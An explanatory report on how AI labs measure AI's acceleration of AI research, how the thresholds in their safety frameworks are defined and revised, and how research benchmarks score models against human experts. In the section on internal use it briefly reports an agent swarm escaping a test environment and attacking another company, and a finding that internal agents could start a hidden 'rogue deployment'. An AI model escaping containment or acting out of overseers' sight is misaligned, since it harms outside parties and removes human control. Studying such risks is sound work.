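# Measuring AI's contribution to AI research, and how the results affect disclosure and release

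## What is being measured, and why laboratories measure it

Companies that develop large AI models use them to help develop the next ones. The models write code, run experiments, monitor training and help researchers interpret the results. If they help enough, AI improves faster than it otherwise would. Several companies try to measure this speedup, and they have promised in published safety policies to take certain steps if it gets large enough.

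The main developers in this report are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Two organisations do much of the independent work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The companies do give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

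### The research cycle

"AI research" covers many kinds of work. Economists who study automation usually split jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. Its entry for computer research scientists is too broad to be much use here, because one listed task, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same list to sort the work that the company's researchers hand to coding agents (models that write and run code over many steps), and calls the categories decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

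An invented example shows what happens in each. A researcher suspects that her company's next model would program better if its training data contained fewer near-identical files. Someone has to decide that the idea deserves staff time and computers that other ideas also need. She then designs a test, deciding which files to drop, how many small models to train with and without them, and what result would count as a success. She builds the filter, the cleaned dataset and the code for the experiment. The small models run for some weeks, and somebody has to notice when a machine fails or a training run goes wrong. She analyses the results and checks that the gain is real and that it persists or grows in larger models. Finally, she reports the finding to the team in charge of the main training run, who must decide whether to use the filter. The next model improves only after they add it. OpenAI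 points out in its description of the process that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

Epoch AI divides the categories further. "Run", for instance, starts with a benchmark (a standard test) and its supporting software and produces a set of results. Its three kinds of work are monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, AI does most of the task from a general request and a person supervises and approves. At 5, people are involved little or not at all. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. The list also describes how people do research, so a system of AI agents might skip some of it. For example, agents with other ways of passing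 on results may never need to write a summary memo.

Such a list shows what a given measurement leaves out. Forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or scores on well-defined programming tasks. But fine-tuning a small language model (training it a little further for some purpose) is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success, so a trend in one may be weak evidence about the other.

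### Four quantities

Someone who claims that AI makes research "ten times faster" could mean any of several things.

One measure is speed on a single task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026, and that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic adds that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

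Laboratories also measure researchers' productivity. The gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also counted lines of code, and the typical engineer merged eight times as many per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This count measures activity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

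A laboratory's rate of progress is a different measure again, of how fast its models improve. The acceleration factor is the current rate divided by the rate in some stated earlier period, so 2x means two years of past progress in one year. The choice of earlier period matters a good deal, since a slow one makes the factor larger. The factor also doesn't identify the cause. A laboratory might speed up because it bought chips at a faster rate than before, raised more money, or hired more people. (Growth in computing power at the old rate does not count, because the baseline already includes it.) AI-attributable acceleration is the part that comes from the use of AI. Estimating it requires an estimate of how fast the laboratory would have progressed without that use, which nobody can observe directly.

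The last quantity is the share of the work that AI does without people. Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but engineers still directed and reviewed that work, so the figure does not measure this share. Much of the work would score below 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose the researcher with the data filter needs 100 days from idea to adoption, and a new coding agent does the building phase on its own, 50 times faster. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the run phase takes machine time but none of her time.

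| Phase | Days before | Days with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | 5 | 5 |
| Design | 10 | 10 |
| Build | 10 | 0.2 |
| Run | 50 | 50 |
| Analyse | 15 | 15 |
| Communicate | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90.2 |

The speed-up on the one task is 50x, and a press release could truthfully lead with that figure. The work that used to take 50 days of the researcher's own time now takes 40.2, even if she watches the agent throughout, so her uplift is about 1.24x. The filter reaches the main training run only 1.11 times as fast, because half of the original calendar time was spent waiting for machines and that wait hasn't changed. The company's acceleration factor is about 1.05x if every team works like hers, one project after another, and half of the yearly improvement in its models comes from ideas of this sort. The other half is assumed to come from larger training runs, which grow as they did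 before. The agent now does 20% of the work that people used to do.

Real figures show a similar but smaller gap. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff estimated their own uplift from the best internal model at up to 12x. METR estimated the company's acceleration factor for the same month at about 2x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company.

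The two figures don't necessarily conflict. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling a laboratory's overall pace would take far more than doubling its researchers' speed, because they also need computers for their experiments and new ideas get harder to find. She roughly guesses that it would take an uplift of about 10x, with wide uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

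### Recursive self-improvement

Discussions of AI-assisted research soon turn to recursive self-improvement (RSI). *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, an event called an intelligence explosion.

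Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term RSI more loosely. In a September 2026 essay quoted by KSL, he defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". By that definition, RSI is a matter of degree and has already begun. This report uses the stricter definition, under which RSI has not begun and AI-assisted research does not count as RSI, because people still choose the goals, judge the results and decide what goes into the next model. OpenAI describes its own research this way. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training at Anthropic, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

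A laboratory can move much faster before RSI arrives, while people are still involved in every project. Here too, the four quantities need not change together. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk assessment, METR (2026) argued that the assessment missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A company that watches only for a fully automated researcher may therefore miss acceleration that happens earlier.

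### Why the pace matters for safety

Safeguards take time to build. Researchers have to find out how a model misbehaves, engineers have to build monitoring that catches it, and governments have to write rules. If two years of AI progress happen in one, they all have half as long to do this, unless their own work speeds up as well.

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. But the company says in the same document that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The effect may also compound, as better models speed up the work on still better ones. In that case, an acceleration factor of 2x would keep rising, and a safety plan that assumed a steady 2x would fall behind.

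Internal use is the use of a model by the company's own staff and agents, often months before release. It makes the problem harder to see from outside. A model used this way can already speed up research and do damage. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face without any customer's involvement. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

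The public record also lags behind the laboratories' internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that METR included in its estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, gave much the same reason for giving METR access. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the pace determines how quickly the risks grow, and that outsiders find it hard to judge because most of the research happens inside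 the laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had said in January that the available evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Companies have other reasons to publish such numbers. OpenAI says it wants an informed public debate and that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR's findings came out, and a company that says its AI speeds up AI development also promotes its product. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account of its productivity, along with a lot of sincere belief. These motives don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to check which of the four quantities a company presents first.

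### From a threshold to a published figure

Companies also use the measurements formally in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that companies adopt these frameworks voluntarily, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would like them to become mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them.

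Most of the results appear in system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests and safety findings. A risk report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of risk across its models, including unreleased ones. The August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version, and METR read both.

The process starts with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, or of effect on research, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns whether AI has plausibly caused the pace of progress to roughly double. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, then take measurements, including scored tasks, usage records, surveys and the trend in the models' scores.

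No single measurement settles whether a company has crossed such a line, so people have to use judgement and may disagree. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra read METR's findings the same week and thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed an early warning threshold.

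After the judgement, the company decides whether to tighten security, restrict internal use, hold back a release, slow training or carry on as before. It then chooses what to publish. Anthropic allowed the highest-level conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to be published, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

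## The thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined how much AI would have to contribute to AI research to require new precautions. Their definitions and the precautions they promise differ. Anthropic has revised its definition several times since 2024.

### Anthropic's definitions, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI that significantly advances AI development could bring changes faster than anyone can evaluate them, and could be an early sign that AI will automate research in other fields. Under the original wording, available in ETO AGORA's database entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would cross the threshold if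 it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with gains in how efficiently algorithms use it.

In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the dramatic acceleration. At AI R&D-4 the company had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the AI governance group GovAI, reports that the company took AI R&D-5 to mean fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only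 the two-years-in-one test.

Readers soon pointed out that this test could refer either to the pace at which models improve or to the uplift in researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April 2026, that it meant the pace. A test of productivity would have put Anthropic well past the threshold, because staff had estimated a fourfold uplift in the March poll.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, was still quoting its wording in mid-November. Anthropic will now consider the threshold met in either of these cases:

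- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five.
- The pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

Dramatic acceleration has three conditions of its own. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities, compared with two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. Second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Third, the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

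Anthropic explains "double" with an example in which, over a baseline year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain altogether. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, which requires a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The acceleration factor is the logarithm of the year's gain divided by the logarithm of the baseline gain, so an 18-fold gain would be an acceleration of only about 1.3 (log 18 / log 9).

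METR's term "early warning threshold" appears to refer to this same Anthropic threshold, since Anthropic has no separate, lower one for AI research. Anthropic suggests, however, that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter consequences may be sensible. The threshold officially covers automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* quotes the company as calling AI research an "early proxy" for the other fields.

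### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

Anthropic lists two sets of measures, one that it plans to carry out itself and one that it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plan starts with ambitious research projects on security. The company will also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will test Claude systematically for misaligned behaviour. It aims to become better at finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Risk reports will describe progress on the plan, and at least one outside expert will review them. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, long before it said that it had reached the threshold.

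The industry-wide recommendations are far more demanding. A developer at this level should make a strong argument that no user, thief or employee will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with its models. This includes thieves working for a leading state and employees as senior as the chief executive. Making that argument would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer should also argue that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

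Crossing the threshold therefore does not by itself stop training or release. Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a model past the threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make the strong argument or no longer had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then delay until it could do the same. Neither promise covers a close race among developers with weak safeguards, the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

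### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI set two levels for "AI self-improvement" in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that speed, OpenAI's example of a generation, the step from o1 to o3, would take about four weeks.

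The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separated acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than at historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are scores on early-warning tests. A model that reaches one might reach the full level before the next round of testing, so the company has to prepare its response then.

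Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks had no equivalent threshold. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The framework from xAI, which develops the Grok models, covered malicious use and loss of control. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each edition.

| Company and edition | Level | Wording in brief | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
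| Anthropic, March 2025 (since dropped) | AI R&D-4 | Fully automates an entry-level, remote-only researcher | None | Affirmative case on misalignment risks |
| Anthropic, March 2025 (since dropped) | AI R&D-5 | Dramatic acceleration in effective scaling | 2018–2024 | Higher safety levels that Anthropic never clearly defined |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated R&D | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the rate of progress | Expected rate without AI, and fastest extended rate seen without AI | Security projects, logging, alignment tests, reviewed risk reports; delay in two situations only |
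| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a model generation in one-fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration level 1 | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster | "Historical rates", no years given | Security at about RAND Level 3; safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
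| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation level 1 | Automates any Google team working to improve AI | None | Security at about RAND Level 4; the same reviews |

### Ability and pace

Some of these definitions, such as AI R&D-4 and Google DeepMind's automation level, concern what a model can do, and staff can in principle check them by testing one model before anybody relies on it. Others concern how the pace of progress at a company has changed over a period of time, so the company may meet the threshold even when a single model does not. Zinner gives an example from November 2026, when Anthropic declared its threshold met one day after the date of a system card in which it judged that its newest released model had not met it.

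A model's ability and the pace of research can also diverge for longer. A company might have a model as good as an entry-level researcher but too few computers to run the extra experiments the model proposes. The company would then cross the AI R&D-4 threshold with almost no change in pace. In its May review, METR raised the opposite case, in which research accelerates substantially before it is fully automated.

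A threshold on ability may be no easier to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessment than it would like. An entry-level researcher does many things that no test covers, and colleagues may disagree about which of them matter.

Thresholds on pace have a problem with timing. Researchers do the work first, then train a model, then test it, so a faster trend in the scores is evidence of research that finished months ago. OpenAI's requirement that the speed-up last for several months guards against mistaking one lucky model for a trend, but it adds to the delay. If "several months" meant six, then by the time OpenAI could declare the test met, its models would have gained two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. (OpenAI could still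 act earlier on the other sign, the superhuman research agent.)

The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic avoid the wait. It relied on them on 10 November 2026, when it based its finding on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that METR had seen forecasts for future models and could not publish them, and that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

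### The baseline problem

The choice of baseline years can decide whether a laboratory reaches 2x. The 81-fold year in Anthropic's example is 2x against a baseline of ninefold gains a year, but it would be only 1.33x if the baseline were 27-fold gains a year.

Nobody can move a baseline fixed in the past, but as time passes, comparisons with it include more growth that has nothing to do with AI doing research, such as growth from larger budgets. If the baseline moves forward each year, the comparison leaves out earlier speedups. A laboratory that speeds up by half every year will always report 1.5x, although after two years it is working 2.25 times as fast as when it started.

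Anthropic's current wording is meant to avoid both faults by basing the baseline only on progress made without significant help from AI. That works if people agree on when the help became significant, and they may not. Zinner writes that Anthropic was fairly confident, in its August 2026 risk report, that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025. If so, and if the faster pace lasted for three model generations, it belongs in the baseline and "double" becomes harder to reach. If AI had already contributed significantly, the baseline is the slower pace before the speed-up. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on its capabilities index (one score combining many benchmarks) was 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, and a modest change of baseline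 could move the central estimate above it.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how the same data can cross a threshold under one definition but not under another. Its models gained an average of 8 points a year on a capabilities index from 2018 to 2024, including 10 in 2024. In 2025 they gained 12 points over three model generations, because the laboratory bought many more chips. In 2026 they gained 20. The staff estimate that without AI the 2026 gain would have been 9.

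| Definition | Comparison | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | 20 / 8 = 2.5x | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: double both baselines | 20 / 9 = 2.2x and 20 / 12 = 1.7x | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: five times the 2024 pace, for several months | 20 / 10 = 2x | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration: substantially faster than historical rates | 2.5x or 1.7x, depending on the years | Probably, but there is no stated number |

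Suppose the staff now forecast a gain of 26 points for 2027, compared with 10 without AI, and expect the pace to keep rising. Because 26 is more than double both 12 and 10, the laboratory crosses Anthropic's current threshold at once, before any of the new models exist.

The figure of 9 points without AI is the weakest number in the example because nobody can observe it. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that such an estimate would not be enough on its own. For example, the laboratory's models might have gained 12 points in 2026, the same as the year before, while staff estimated that they would have gained only 5 without AI. AI would then be more than doubling the pace of progress, but that pace would be steady. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because a slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling the help from AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of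 dramatic recursive self-improvement, and the company concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The decision makes sense if the worry is that there will be too little time to put safeguards in place, since there is as much time as before. It makes less sense if the worry is that a laboratory has come to depend on AI systems it cannot fully check. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that, which covers heavily used AI systems with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for sabotage.

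### Did Anthropic loosen its promises as its models approached them?

The earliest dispute concerns AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, the numbered sets of safeguards that Anthropic's thresholds used to trigger. In September 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this on the day of the release. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to such thresholds, and that these were still missing.

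Anthropic recorded in its changelog, under 31 March 2025, that it would no longer keep a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Its stated reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the commitment would add needless complexity. Anthropic therefore withdrew the commitment before the release, as its own procedure allowed. But it did so less than two months before the commitment would have delayed a model, and the summary of that revision on its policy page does not mention the withdrawal.

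Anthropic also removed AI R&D-4 at an awkward time. It published its admission that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out on 10 February 2026, and two weeks later version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. As a partial substitute, Anthropic had already volunteered to report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Williams and Freund think that risk reports may include some of the same analysis. The July revision also came shortly before a judgement about the threshold. It took effect one week before the date at which the August risk report assessed the company's models.

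The end of the pause pledge was the most criticized change. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if it was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic also described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

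Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so a model could clearly approach one without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, a single company might find the safeguards at the higher levels impossible to build. RAND describes Level 5, its highest, as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

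The old pledge always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

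They still came to prefer the new version, after a negative first reaction. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and the last option was the most honest. They also accept the company's point that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because the consequences of admitting it would be so burdensome. Consistent with this argument, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met less than nine months after the rewrite, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop anything. But outsiders learn less about how seriously a company takes the risk from a declaration that commits it to so little.

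Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in the April 2025 edition of its framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

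## Research tasks scored against human experts

Some of the thresholds concern what a model can do. The most direct way to check them is to give the model and skilled people the same research work and compare the results. A research-task benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks. Each task has starting code, a numerical goal, a budget of time and computing power, and a scorer, usually a short program, that turns the result into a number. The people's results form the human baseline. Without one, it is hard to say whether a score of 0.7 is good or bad.

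### One task, step by step

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven machine-learning engineering tasks that should each take an expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists all seven. Two involve improving speed, such as writing a fast kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip). Three involve reducing prediction error, such as repairing a language model after someone has shuffled the table of numbers that represents its words. The last two involve raising success rates. In one, the participant turns GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a chatbot that competes with two other versions of GPT-2.

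In the other speed task, the participant gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing what it does. She might time each part of the script and find that the GPU sits idle while the script prepares the next batch of data. She would then rewrite that part, rerun the script to check that the trained model comes out the same, and look for the next delay. An AI agent can do the same by typing commands and reading the output. At the end, the scorer uses the final script to fine-tune a model on 1,000 examples and records the logarithm of the time taken.

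Nobody can sensibly average the logarithm of a running time with a chatbot's win rate, so the makers put all the tasks on one scale:

normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

"Start" is the score of the code that every participant receives, and "reference" is the score of a good solution that the makers prepared. A participant who changes nothing gets 0, one who matches the reference gets 1, and one who beats it gets more than 1. The table shows scores for a script that takes 256 seconds at the start and 32 seconds in the reference solution (both figures are invented). The last column shows what the scores would be without the logarithm.

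| Final running time | Normalised score | Score using plain seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 256 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 128 seconds | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 64 seconds | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 32 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 seconds | 1.33 | 1.07 |

With the logarithm, every halving of the time earns the same credit. If the score used plain seconds, the first halving would earn more than half of the credit and the last almost none, although the last may well be the hardest. The scorer for two of the prediction tasks similarly subtracts 1.5 from the model's error before taking the logarithm, so cutting the error from 2.0 to 1.9 counts about three times as much as cutting it from 3.0 to 2.9.

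METR drew its experts from a pool of professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for good results. The experts had eight hours to get the highest score they could. They could use AI tools, so they may have scored higher than unaided people would have.

Kwa and colleagues later turned each RE-Bench score into a pass or a fail. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives the pass rates from METR's published records. GPT-4o never passed, while OpenAI's o3 passed 19% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 97%. Much stronger models than Opus 4.6 have come out since, so RE-Bench can no longer distinguish between the best models, at least with this pass mark.

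Whether an agent or a human expert scores higher can depend on the time limit. For example, an agent might score 0.50 after one hour and gain only 0.02 in each further hour, while an expert spends the first two hours reading and then gains 0.15 an hour. The agent would lead by 0.52 to 0 after two hours, they would tie at 0.60 after six, and the expert would lead by 0.90 to 0.64 after eight. Early agents on PaperBench, a test of replicating published research, did level off in this way. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cites PaperBench's finding that two standard agents improved little after the first hour, and stops its own runs at that point to save money.

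### Competitions, papers and post-training

RE-Bench has only seven tasks, so doing badly on one or two can lower a model's score a lot. That could explain why GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25% of the time, less than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The software around the model could also have lowered its score, even if the model is no worse at research.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses a larger set of tasks, drawn from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Kaggle's public leaderboards provided a human baseline, so the researchers didn't have to hire anyone. The best agent at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview with extra software to organise its attempts, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

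According to *AutoMLGen* (2025), engineers picked the 75 competitions by hand from 586 candidates, and an agent has 24 hours for each. The benchmark's makers also split the data into a new training set and a hidden test set. The medals are therefore approximate, because the agent and the people on the leaderboard are scored on different examples. The models may also have read about the old competitions during training, a problem that Chan and colleagues examined.

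*The FM Agent* (2025) takes its agent's Kaggle medal rate to suggest that the agent can outperform most human machine-learning researchers in specific, complex tasks. But Kaggle is open to students and hobbyists, so an agent that beats most entrants may not beat most researchers. Competition organisers have also already chosen the question, collected the data and decided how to measure success. In the data-filter example, these steps are the "decide" and "design" phases and part of "build".

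*PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to academic work, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of a published AI paper from scratch. No single measurement captures success, so the team broke each paper down into a tree of requirements, which the paper's original authors checked. Each branch ends in yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code contains a particular method. An AI model answers them, and the score is the weighted share of "yes" answers.

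Suppose a paper's tree gives 40% of the weight to writing the code, 20% to running it and 40% to matching the published results. An agent that satisfies 80% of the first branch, half of the second and a quarter of the third scores 0.32 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.52. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code and never runs it. The same agent would score 0.80 there, so a reader has to check which version a company used.

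Even the full version leaves out much of the uncertainty of research. The agent learns from the paper which idea to try and what result to expect. The original researchers did not know whether the idea would work, and they may have dropped several others first.

A newly trained "base" model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful chatbot by post-training it on examples and feedback. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank and colleagues gave agents this task, with a small base model, a test on which to improve it, and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia graphics chip. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), the agent has to find data, choose a training recipe, train the model, look at the result and try again.

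In March 2026 the best agent brought the base models to an average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has newer results, from November, for the base model Qwen3-4B. The table gives the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general-purpose agent tested there, on four of the seven tests. The normalised scores use the same formula as before, with the base model as the start and the developer's version as the reference.

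| Test | Base model | Post-trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Post-trained by the developer | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.00 | 93.50 | 84.00 | 1.11 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.08 | 74.98 | 82.18 | 0.88 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.10 | 56.10 | 70.12 | 0.78 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 0.42 | 13.57 | 49.20 | 0.27 |
| Weighted average of all seven tests | 4.52 | 36.48 | 44.81 | 0.79 |

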